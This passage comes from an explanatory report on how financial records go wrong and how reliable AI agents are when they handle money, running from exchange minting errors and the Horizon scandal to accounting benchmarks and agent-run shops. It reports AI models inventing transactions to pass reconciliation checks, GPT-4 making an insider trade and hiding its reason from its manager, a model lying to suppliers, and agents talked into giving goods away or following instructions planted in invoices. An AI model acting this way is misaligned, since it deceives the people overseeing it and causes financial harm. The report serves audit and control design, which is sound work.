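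DL News reports that the same wallet had burned $300 million of PYUSD a few minutes earlier, and that it minted $300 million after the $300 trillion was gone. Paxos was probably trying to recreate the $300 million it had just burned. It made exactly a million times too much, which looks like a mistake in the units or the number of zeros.

The tokens never left Paxos's own wallets, so it could destroy them without anyone's consent. The blockchain still shows the mistake and the later transaction that cancelled it. If Paxos had sent the tokens to somebody else, the recipient could have started exchanging them for other assets within minutes.

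A supply cap tied to reserves would have blocked the mint. Suppose an issuer has $2.5 billion in reserve and $2.5 billion of tokens in circulation. If it burns $300 million of tokens, the supply falls to $2.2 billion and the issuer can mint up to $300 million. That covers the intended transfer, but the cap would block even one dollar more.

A program on a blockchain can't check a bank balance directly, so someone has to report the reserves to it, and the cap will be wrong if the report is wrong. A fixed limit, such as $1 billion of new tokens a day, needs no report and would have stopped the $300 trillion error, but it would miss errors below the limit.

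### Bithumb: bitcoin that did not exist

Around 7 p.m. on 6 February 2026, Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest crypto exchange, meant to pay customers promotional rewards totaling 620,000 won (about $420). An employee's input error instead credited them with 620,000 bitcoin (about $41 billion). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026) counted 249 recipients, one of whom received 50,000 bitcoin. Bithumb said in a notice, reported in Bloomingbit's *Bithumb*, that the payout covered 695 people.

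The exchange had far less bitcoin than that. At the end of September 2025, it held 175 bitcoin of its own and 42,619 for customers (Jin, 2026, *Bithumb’s Bitcoin blooper exposes structural weakness at crypto exchanges*). Like most exchanges, Bithumb records its customers' trades in an internal ledger, not on the blockchain. A customer's balance is therefore only a claim on the exchange, and Bithumb's software could increase it without moving any bitcoin.

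Some recipients sold at once, and the price of bitcoin on the exchange dropped sharply. Bithumb noticed the error after 20 minutes and suspended trading and withdrawals 15 minutes later. Recipients hadn't yet sold 99.7% of the bitcoin, so Bithumb could take it back by correcting its own ledger. It also recovered 93% of what they had sold, which left about 125 bitcoin missing, worth some $8 million at that day's price. Bithumb said it would cover the shortfall, and it also paid users about $1.6 million in compensation, according to *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026).

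The system should have blocked any credit that would raise the sum of all customers' balances above the coins in the exchange's wallets. Critics quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily suggested a similar limit, saying that it should have blocked any payout larger than the exchange's holdings. But the average recipient was credited with about 2,490 bitcoin, far less than Bithumb held, so a program that compared each credit separately with total holdings would have let most of them through. On the September figures, a limit on the sum of balances would have left room for only the 175 bitcoin that Bithumb itself owned, so the first credit of average size would have failed.

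Even 175 bitcoin was worth about $12 million, far more than the $420 budgeted for the promotion. Bithumb could have avoided such an expensive mistake by paying the rewards from a separate account that held only the promotion's 620,000 won. Neither limit was in place, and Bithumb's chief conceded at a parliamentary hearing that the system could in theory have credited 10 million bitcoin, about half of all the bitcoin in existence (Financial News, 2026).

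Other Korean exchanges had similar weaknesses. After the incident, regulators inspected the five largest. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) reports that three of them compared their ledgers with their wallets only once every 24 hours. Inspectors also found no adequate kill switches for halting trading when the two records differed widely. *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로* (채, 2026), a Korean news report, adds that four exchanges paid out such rewards on one person's approval.

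The Commission decided to require a comparison every five minutes and an automatic halt after a large mismatch. According to 채, it chose five minutes partly because no exchange had achieved a shorter interval. At Bithumb, this would probably have stopped trading after about five minutes instead of 35. But a customer can sell in seconds, and once coins leave for an outside wallet, the exchange can't recover them by correcting its ledger. The comparison is still a good detective control against many kinds of false records.

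To prevent errors, the Commission also plans to require exchanges to keep high-risk payouts in separate accounts and use software that automatically blocks any payout whose unit or quantity doesn't match the plan. It also proposed making exchanges strictly liable for losses from system errors, so that customers wouldn't have to prove negligence (Financial Services Commission, *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts*, 2026). At the end of October 2026, the authorities still had not decided Bithumb's penalty, according to 정's *빗썸, '유령코인' 악몽에 해킹까지…당국 제재·IPO 리스크 확산*.

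### Banknotes

A cash machine can't pay out notes it doesn't hold, so it has a built-in limit of the kind Bithumb lacked. A machine loaded with $80,000 can lose at most that sum plus whatever customers deposit. Banks and shops mainly worry about smaller losses from miscounts, forged notes and theft by the people who open the machines.

A cash recycler takes in notes, checks that they are genuine, and pays them out to later customers. This means staff refill it less often, but its recorded balance depends on hundreds of automatic counts. If it starts with $80,000, takes in $45,000 and pays out $70,000, it should contain $55,000, and a physical count checks whether it does.

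A physical count of the cash can reveal errors that the machine's log doesn't contain. If an employee loads $50 notes into the compartment for $20 notes, a customer who withdraws $100 receives five $50 notes, or $250, but the log records a correct withdrawal of $100. Counting machines reduce human error in the count, but someone still has to check them regularly with a bundle of known value.

Deposit safes in shops count the day's takings as staff insert them. Some banks credit the shop based on that count, before an armoured van has collected the notes. The bank relies on the safe's count until the carrier recounts the notes at its own premises.

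Vault systems can record every opening and keep the door locked outside set hours, but an authorised person can still steal while the door is open. Dual custody makes this harder by requiring two people to open the vault together, each with half of the combination. It fails if one person gives the other their half to save time, much as maker-checker fails when two colleagues share a password.

In a blind count, the person counting the cash doesn't know the expected total. A supervisor who has that figure compares it with the count afterwards. Someone who knows that the machine should contain $55,000 may stop checking as soon as the count comes to $55,000, or may take any surplus and report that sum. Surprise audits are meant to catch employees who cover a shortage by borrowing notes from another till or vault just before a scheduled count. The auditors should therefore seal every place where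 the branch keeps cash before they start counting.

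## How do financial systems come to report what is not true, and how is it found out?

A surprise count of banknotes can expose a false record because the notes exist independently of the record. Most other assets cannot be counted this way. Directors, lenders and tax offices usually learn what a company owns and owes from its systems' reports, which can be false for different reasons. A software fault may have put a wrong figure in the record. A system may have made its figures pass a check without doing the work the check was meant to test. Or an AI agent may have given a false account of its own actions.

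### Horizon: shortfalls that existed only in the record

In 1999 the UK Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon, which the computer company Fujitsu built and ran. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, often inside their own shops. They regularly counted their cash and stock, and Horizon compared the count with its own records. If the count was lower, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

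Some of these differences came from Horizon itself. In October 2015 a screen froze while a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash for customers. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded four deliveries instead of one, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. The High Court (2019) considered this fault and many others, and found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the years in which each fault affected branches.

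Horizon's comparison of the count with the record found a disagreement but couldn't show which side was wrong, and the Post Office usually assumed that the branch was. A third record would often have resolved the disagreement. At Dalmellington, for example, someone could have checked how many times the £8,000 had been sent.

People believed the Post Office's Horizon system partly because English courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it had not. Subpostmasters could hardly produce such evidence because Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the scandal, speaks of a "misplaced reliance" on Horizon's accuracy in *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*.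 The people who could have corrected the courts didn't do so. According to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims*, Williams found that senior and junior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors. A number of senior people knew of bugs in the first version and still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) quotes him.

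Horizon also had no button for disputing a shortfall. A subpostmaster who wanted to keep trading had to accept the figure, even when Horizon's record was wrong. Some honest subpostmasters declared cash they didn't have so that the accounts would balance, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting.

Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and some went to prison. A group of 555 claimants sued the Post Office, which settled for about £58 million in December 2019, days before the judgment on Horizon's faults. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, conclude that the litigation shows the importance of careful expert and factual evidence. Patrick Green led the claimants' legal team. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most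 of the others by statute in 2024. The inquiry found that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* recommends compensation for close family members and a permanent public body to run compensation schemes. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair, Railton, admits that the Post Office "did not listen to postmasters".

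JPMorgan's records were also wrong, because a spreadsheet halved changes in rates and so understated risk. But nobody could dispute that the bank had lost money, whereas at the Post Office the false figure was itself the evidence of a loss.

### AccountingBench: making the numbers agree

In 2025 Penrose, a New York company that sells accounting software, tested whether language models could keep a company's books for a year. Penrose had a commercial interest in the result, since poor bookkeeping by general-purpose models makes a specialised product look more necessary. The test, called AccountingBench, used the records of one real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The records came from Stripe, Ramp, Rippling and Mercury, which the company used for card payments, expenses, payroll and banking, according to Penrose's launch post, copied on frontpage.

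Each model had to "close the books" every month by recording every transaction, comparing the balances with other records and finalizing the figures before starting the next month. Penrose compared the results with those of a certified public accountant. The models had software tools and could write new ones, so the test measured more than mental arithmetic.

After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the balances were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models put transactions in the wrong category or recorded them before understanding the source data, then struggled to undo the mistakes. Because each month opens with the previous month's closing balances, old errors stay in the books. Uncorrected errors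 of 1% a month, always in the same direction, would add up to 12% in a year. The models could therefore have ended up 15% off without becoming much worse at bookkeeping, although Penrose also described their later behaviour as erratic.

The models kept passing the reconciliation checks throughout. According to Penrose, in a passage quoted in a discussion on frontpage, models can cheat the check by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up". Penrose's instructions had explicitly forbidden this. Human bookkeepers also invent entries to make accounts balance, and call such an entry a plug. An invented sale looks like any other sale, whereas a labelled plug at least shows the next reader where the problem is.

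AccountingBench covers one company, one year and models that their makers have since replaced, so its 15% figure is a poor guide to what a current model would do. A current model would probably still have the opportunity to cheat, though, because the check itself creates it. A program that must make two totals agree before it may continue can either find the error or add a false entry, and adding a false entry is often less work.

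### What tests of newer models found

In *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a group of mostly Indian university researchers tested six models' bookkeeping separately from their reports on it. The models received invoices, bank statements and contracts for invented companies, and had to write the accounting entries and then report the balance sheet. The researchers also ran each model's entries through an ordinary accounting program to calculate the balance sheet they implied.

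GPT-5 did best, reporting an exactly correct balance sheet in about 46% of cases. DeepSeek Chat's entries added up to the correct balance sheet 47% of the time, but the balance sheet it reported was correct only 7% of the time, so it was usually wrong even when the entries were right. A firm can avoid most of this error by never letting the model total the entries.

The researchers then told the models where their reported balance sheet differed from their entries, and gave them one chance to revise. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models tested. But some cases contained contradictory documents, such as an invoice whose total didn't match its lines, and there the models should have reported the contradiction and produced no balance sheet. Claude Haiku 4.5 became 52 points worse at this. Gemini 3 Flash became 13 points worse, which could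 have been chance. Feedback only on whether the numbers agree seems to push weaker models towards making them agree, which may be what happened at Penrose.

None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger ones on 160 tasks at ten invented companies. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the graders' criteria. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts. These figures understate what the models can do in ordinary work, because the researchers chose companies where earlier models had done badly on the tasks. Mercor built the test with Ramp, a company that has its own accounting agent.

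One of their practice tasks shows how a model can reconcile two records and still miss the error the check was meant to find. A law firm pays some costs on behalf of clients and records them as money the clients owe. Muse Spark 1.1 had to compare the list of these costs with the general ledger and check that the firm had classified its costs properly. It found $0.00 in both and reported that they agreed. But the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as its own expense, so the amount was missing from both records. The model had found the bills but never opened the document showing that the client would pay them.

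Results were better in *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), a test of junior auditors' work. Several of the researchers work for the audit company Modus. The best of eleven models passed 69% of its attempts, and it passed 44% of the tasks on all eight attempts. If it had had the same 69% chance of passing every task on each attempt, it would have passed only about 5% (0.69⁸) of them all eight times. Instead, it was dependable on 20 of the 45 tasks and passed the other 25 a little under half the time. Running the model again and comparing answers would reveal some of those failures, but not a mistake it makes every time. The researchers also warn that a pass covers about ten selected points in a workpaper and doesn't mean that the rest is free of errors.

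### The trading agent that hid its reason

The third cause is different because the transaction record may be accurate. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 act as a stock trader at an invented firm. In this simulation, it could read messages, look at the market and place trades. It could also reason in a scratchpad that its manager did not see.

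The researchers put the model under pressure. The manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed a better quarter, and the model's search for good trades failed. Then a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. Trading on the tip would be illegal, and the model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

GPT-4 made the trade in roughly three quarters of the runs. In about nine out of ten of those, or about two thirds of all runs, its report to the manager gave another reason, such as market analysis, and left out the tip. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger beforehand, it usually kept to the false story. Less pressure and clearer prohibitions made the trade less common. Removing the scratchpad did not eliminate the behaviour.

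The researchers had built this one scenario to find out whether a model trained to be honest would ever do such a thing without being told to. GPT-4 did, but the rates are weak evidence of how often a trading agent would do it at a real firm. The scenario put unusually concentrated pressure on the model, no real money was involved, and GPT-4 may have been continuing a familiar kind of story about a desperate trader. The model is also long out of date.

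In a broader test in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI counted how often models secretly withheld or distorted relevant information across more than 180 artificial situations. OpenAI's o3 did this in 13% of cases and o4-mini in 8.7%. Training aimed at the problem brought both rates below 0.5%. But the training also made the models more likely to mention that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that models behaved better when they thought so, so the rate in real use could be higher than measured.

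The accounting tests of 2026 were not designed to detect concealment and could easily miss it. The program that grades APEX-Accounting receives a model's final answer but not the steps that led to it. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to deceive anyone, but the charity would have a false record of the donor's agreement. Its auditor would have to discover that the donor hadn't agreed, and could do so without determining what the model intended.

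### A false entry, a balance check and a bank statement

In accounting, every transaction changes at least two figures, so that what a company owns always equals what it owes plus what belongs to its owners. This old internal check catches a half-made entry, but it can't catch a complete entry for something that never happened.

Suppose a company with no debts begins June with $500,000 in the bank, and a customer, Adams, owes it $40,000. On 30 June an AI agent invents a $40,000 cash sale to somebody else, adding $40,000 to cash and $40,000 to profit, which belongs to the owners. The table shows the company's ledger beside two versions of what really happened in June.

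| | Agent's ledger | Truth if Adams has not paid | Truth if Adams paid on 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in the bank | $540,000 | $500,000 | $540,000 |
| Owed by Adams | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Total assets | $580,000 | $540,000 | $540,000 |
| Belongs to the owners | $580,000 | $540,000 | $540,000 |

The ledger passes the internal check because both figures are $580,000. If Adams has not paid, comparing the ledger with the bank statement exposes the false sale, because the bank balance is $40,000 lower than the ledger balance.

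If Adams has paid and the agent overlooked the deposit, the invented sale makes the ledger's closing balance agree with the bank's. A reconciliation that compares only closing balances will then pass books that overstate profit by $40,000. The company may also chase Adams for money it has already received. To find the error, someone has to match the individual lines. Adams's 12 June deposit on the bank statement and a 30 June receipt in the ledger will have no match.

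The statement also has to come from the bank. Satyam, an Indian software company whose fraud came to light in 2009, had shown its auditors forged bank records. If the agent that keeps the ledger also downloads, converts and files the statement, the reviewer may be comparing two records produced by the same agent. The reviewer should fetch the statement separately, preferably through an account the agent can't access. Bybit's signers had no such second source and relied on one supplier's screen to see what they were signing.

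### Tracing the sale back to the customer

Even a genuine bank statement can mislead. The Journal of Accountancy describes borrowers who send their own money to a third party, who pays it back into the company's account so that a false invoice looks paid. The deposit then matches the invoice, so the reviewer has to ask who made the payment and what it was for.

Auditors do this by following a sale to its source documents. They compare the customer's order, the carrier's delivery record and the invoice, much as the manufacturer's software did before paying its supplier. The invoice is the weakest of these documents because the seller writes it. The order and delivery record are better evidence if they come from the customer and the carrier, but much worse if the reviewer has only copies from the seller's files. A service may involve no delivery, so the reviewer needs something like timesheets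 that the customer signed.

A reviewer can also contact the customer, as another article in the Journal of Accountancy suggests. In the example, Adams would say that he paid on 12 June. An invented customer may have a false address or a post office box, and a fraudster can arrange for an accomplice to answer, so the reviewer should find the contact details independently.

Language models are not yet good at citing the documents behind an accounting entry. In one part of the test by Tumpati and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries whose account and amount it got right. Stronger instructions to cite properly barely helped. A list of sources beside each entry may therefore look like an audit trail without supporting the entry, so someone has to open a few of the sources and check.

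If 2% of entries are false and an auditor picks 60 at random, the chance of picking at least one false entry is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. If only one of 1,000 entries is false, the chance is 6%. Auditors can improve their chances by picking dollars at random instead of entries, which makes a $40,000 sale a hundred times as likely to be picked as a $400 one. If 15% of the recorded dollars were false, 20 such picks would include at least one false dollar about 96% of the time.

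A sample drawn from the ledger can expose invented sales, but it cannot include a payment that nobody recorded. To find missing entries, the auditor should also start with bank statements or delivery records and look for each item in the ledger.

Sampling can be combined with searches for odd patterns. At Satyam, people with special access entered about 100 false invoices a month for five years, around 6,000 in all, and hid them from the managers who would have questioned them. A separate batch of 27 invoices in 2006 were all for multiples of $5,000, the Journal of Accountancy reports, and a search for round amounts would have listed them. Such a search takes little effort to run, but it is easy to defeat, and a language model asked for a realistic invoice would probably not choose a round number.

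### Logs that the actor cannot rewrite

Bank statements and delivery records show what happened outside the company, but not who made a ledger entry or what an agent had read before it traded. A firm needs a log to record these, and the agent must not be able to edit it.

A tamper-evident log makes changes visible by using a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one character produces a different code, and nobody can practically construct other data with the same one. Each log entry is hashed together with the code of the entry before it:

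hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous code and H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 500 of 10,000, its code and the 9,500 codes after it are no longer correct.

A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes. The firm should therefore send the latest code to an outsider, such as its auditor, every hour or every day. A rewritten log would then end in a different code from the one the auditor holds. The method can't repair a changed entry or prevent anyone from deleting the log, so the firm also needs a copy that the agent and its administrators can't reach.

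It also does nothing about an entry that was false when written. If Horizon had used hashes, they would have protected the false record of four £8,000 deliveries. An agent that writes its own log can describe a trade falsely or leave it out. The software that carries out the agent's requests should write the log instead, recording each message delivered to the agent and each order it sends, with the time. It should number the entries so that a gap is obvious.

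*AccountAgent* (2026) proposes an accounting assistant that would log each action with the time and the person or program responsible, and would enforce maker-checker through its access rules. The paper describes a design and gives no evidence of how well it would resist an administrator or an agent that tries to bypass it.

### Is an agent's explanation evidence?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a firm could keep this text and show it to the auditor. It would have been valuable in the 2023 experiment, where the scratchpad often discussed the tip and the risk of using it, while the message to the manager didn't mention the tip.

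A model's written reasoning is less useful when it shows nothing wrong. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The rest of the time, the models gave other reasons for the answer. Later models may omit less, but a reader can't tell from one explanation whether something is missing. Some suppliers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, possibly written by another model.

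Auditors often ask employees about transactions, but under American auditing standards an employee's answer is not sufficient evidence by itself. Auditors should treat an agent's reasoning in about the same way. If the reasoning mentions a tip, an invented entry or a way around a check, somebody should investigate. If the agent writes that it checked the delivery record, the auditor should check the log to see whether it opened that record, and then open the record too.

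The log would also have been enough to catch GPT-4's trade. It would show a message about the merger, an order for the same company's shares soon afterwards, and a report to the manager that mentioned only market analysis. A compliance officer who read those entries in order would know to ask whether the message had prompted the trade, even without seeing the scratchpad.

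## How reliable are AI agents when they are given money to manage?

Firms with complete logs can count how often their agents make mistakes with money, but they rarely publish the counts. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from researchers and AI companies that gave agents a small shop, a portfolio or an invented payment problem to manage. The sums were mostly small or imaginary, which limits what a bank can learn from the results. But the reports describe individual mistakes in unusual detail, and an agent managing $4 million could make several of the same mistakes just as easily.

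### A simulated vending machine

The founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but performance often deteriorated over a long run. A second version covers a simulated year and adds suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. A model's score is its average over five runs (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*).

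Each run starts with $500. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500, according to Futurism. In August 2026, Andon Labs reported on a contest in which three newer models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition changes prices and sales, so this result doesn't show how much better Opus 5 is than Opus 4.6.

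Averages also hide the result a treasurer would worry about most, a run that loses all the money. The average is $8,000 whether five runs each end with $8,000 or four end with $10,000 and one ends with nothing.

Newer models don't always manage money better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was a step back in performance, although it behaved more honestly than earlier models. Its successor in the tests, Claude Fable 5, returned to deceptive negotiation. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. A company therefore can't assume that its agent will manage money better when the AI provider replaces the model. The final balance wouldn't reveal such a lie, and *AutoVend* (2026), which reviews several newer tests of this kind, notes that final results alone reveal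 little about why agents succeed or fail.

### Real shops

In early 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment, and it lost money. Anthropic reported that the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the employee discount, the agent announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

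For a second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 and gave the agent better tools. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). One of the most effective changes was a simple rule that the agent had to check both price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting either.

Anthropic also added a second agent, as the shop's chief executive, to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. In the earlier formula for several approvers, shared blind spots raise c, the share of errors that mislead everyone in the same way. A limit on the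 total value the shop gave away, including discounts, refunds and credits, would probably have worked better than a second agent.

People also contributed to the better results. The agent had no access to a payment interface, so it had to go through a human for every purchase, and Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing it for discounts. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at The Wall Street Journal, who tested the shop next, talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory. The journalists were more persistent than ordinary shoppers, but a fraudster hoping to collect $4 million might be more persistent still.

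A larger trial began in San Francisco in spring 2026, when Andon Labs gave an agent $100,000 and a corporate credit card to open a real shop. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). It chose the stock and hired two people, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day. By September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to the headline of an SFGATE report in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Another agent had been running a café in Stockholm for the company for two weeks when PYMNTS published a much more positive headline, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

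Neither headline is strong evidence about reliability. The founders never expected the San Francisco shop to make much money, and Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that its rent is $7,500 a month. Many human shopkeepers would also lose money on those terms. The forgotten shift is better evidence, because it would have been a mistake however many customers came.

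### Trading on live prices

Tests on live markets avoid the problem that a language model may remember past prices. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) has models manage a whole portfolio using live data. It found that ordinary tests of language models were a poor guide to how well they traded. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compared four agent designs, with different language models, on live cryptocurrency and stock markets. Some designs took aggressive risks and others traded cautiously, and the design affected the results more than the choice of model did. A validator should therefore test the complete agent, including its instructions and memory, because a good result for the model alone may not carry over.

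The profits in such tests are much harder to interpret than the behaviour. Suppose ten agents with no skill trade cryptocurrencies independently for six weeks, and their returns have a standard deviation of 50% a year, or about 50% × √(6 ÷ 52) = 17% over six weeks. The best of ten results lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent will typically gain about 26% and appear skilled, like the best of the 1,000 worthless strategies described earlier. The worst will typically lose about as much.

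A six-week test can still reveal operational mistakes. If an agent places 2,000 orders, the tester can check whether each one was for the right instrument, was the right size and complied with the limits. An agent that misreads its own holdings twice in that time has a reliability problem, even if it ranks first among the agents tested.

### False news and persuasive strangers

A trading agent that reads the news can also act on false reports. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) showed three language models a fake headline, and the models sold their whole positions. They did the same when shown historical hoaxes, including the fake press release about the technology company Emulex in 2000.

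That false report fooled human investors too, and Emulex lost more than half its market value before the exchange halted trading. Selling on an unconfirmed report can be reasonable, because the report may be true and other investors may sell first. But an agent could sell a small part of the holding immediately and look for a second source before selling the rest.

None of the 15 academic designs the paper reviewed both checked where a report came from and looked for confirmation elsewhere. None described a halt that works without consulting the language model. Seven had released their code, and none of those enforced a stop-loss (an automatic sale once losses reach a set level) or a position limit outside the model. A regulated trading firm would have to add such limits anyway, but the paper warns that people who build agents for real money copy these designs.

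Anyone who can send an agent a document can try to give it instructions. An invoice might contain instructions for the agent, perhaps in print too small for a person to notice. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the text of the invoice as one stream of words, and it doesn't reliably tell them apart.

Testers at Anthropic's shop misled its agent without using hidden text. While the agent was collecting suggestions for the chief executive's name, an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for one of them, and the agent accepted this without evidence. It then confused choosing a name with choosing a chief executive, and announced that a staff member called Mihir had won the position. The organisers had to take the job back from him. In a payments department, the same mistake could give a stranger the authority to approve transfers.

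### A bank's cash for the day

Banks that settle large payments through a central bank need money available there throughout the day. They can obtain it against collateral, at a cost, or wait for incoming payments and use those. Waiting is cheaper, but it delays their own payments, some of which are urgent.

In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on simplified versions of this decision. The two economists work at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and the Bank of Canada. They typed each problem into ChatGPT ten times, each time in a new session. The tests involved no real money, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

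| Problem | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment may follow. | Hold both payments | 10 of 10 |
| $10 available, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. There is a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next. | Send only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
| Choose how much money to obtain in advance at a cost of 1.5%. A $5 payment is waiting, an urgent $10 payment is 90% likely, and two incoming payments of $5 are each 99% likely. | Obtain $5 | 8 of 10 |

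The economists concluded that the agent closely replicated prudent cash management. It was certainly consistent, but a consistent answer can be wrong every time.

In the first problem, the model still held both small payments in all ten runs when the chance of the urgent payment was lowered to 0.5%, and in seven of ten at 0.1%. The prompt gave no costs for delay, so nobody can prove this answer wrong. But in the third problem, delaying an ordinary payment costs 1% of its value. At that rate, holding the two small payments, worth $2 in total, would cost two cents. A 0.5% risk would justify that only if delaying the urgent $10 payment cost at least $4, or 40% of its value, and in the third problem it costs 1.5%. A bank that followed the model's advice would delay customers' payments every day in case of an urgent payment that came about once in 200 days.

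The usual answer to the second problem, sending the $1, is also doubtful, and the economists called it "not fully optimal". Whether the bank sends the $1 or the $2, it will have $10 for the urgent payment only if the incoming $2 arrives. Sending the $2 would therefore have settled twice as much with the same 90% chance of having enough. The one advantage of sending the $1 is that the bank would be short by $1 instead of $2 if the money didn't arrive.

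The third answer is good, although the model gave it least consistently. Obtaining $5 costs 7.5 cents. With no cash, the bank would have a 90% chance of delaying the $10 payment, at an average cost of 13.5 cents before any borrowing. But the published summary of the model's reasoning wrongly gives the chance of having to borrow as 0.045%. It covers only the case in which both incoming payments fail to arrive. One missing payment is enough, so the real chance is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) = 1.8%, or 40 times the published figure. The error didn't affect the answer here because more cash would still have cost more than it saved, but it could have with other numbers.

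The economists also had a newer ChatGPT agent fill in an online form of such questions by itself. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million. The agent tended to ask for a human in these cases. This is encouraging, although including "verify" and "flag" among the multiple-choice answers makes suspicious instructions easier to spot. In the journal version of the study, Aldasoro and Desai more cautiously call the recommendations "broadly consistent" with key practices and say that such models may assist with routine decisions.

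### Lobstar Wilde

The best-known loss by an agent with its own wallet happened in February 2026. Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, had built an agent called Lobstar Wilde and given it about $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. The agent's task was to turn this into $1 million, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). A Boston 25 News article produced by the website Finder adds that the agent's instructions included the words "make no mistakes".

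On 22 February, a user of the social network X asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $300, for a medical expense. The agent sent him its entire holding of 52.4 million LOBSTAR, a token that shared the agent's name, and the transfer could not be reversed. The holding was worth about $250,000 according to the agent and about $442,000 according to Whale Alert. Both valuations use market prices, which selling that many tokens would have pushed down, so the true loss was probably smaller. The recipient sold part of the holding for about $40,000.

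According to BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026), Pash wrote that the agent had lost the record of its conversation in a crash and forgotten that it already held an allocation of tokens, so it was wrong about its balance when it came to make a small donation. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* gives the same explanation and adds that, after the restart, the agent treated all the tokens in the wallet as newly bought.

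Other commentators think the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but made a decimal error and sent a thousand times as many. This fits the prices, but it would be a strange coincidence if a thousand times the right amount were exactly what the wallet held. Pash's account explains why the agent sent everything. He was describing a failure of his own product, but he was also in the best position to know what had happened.

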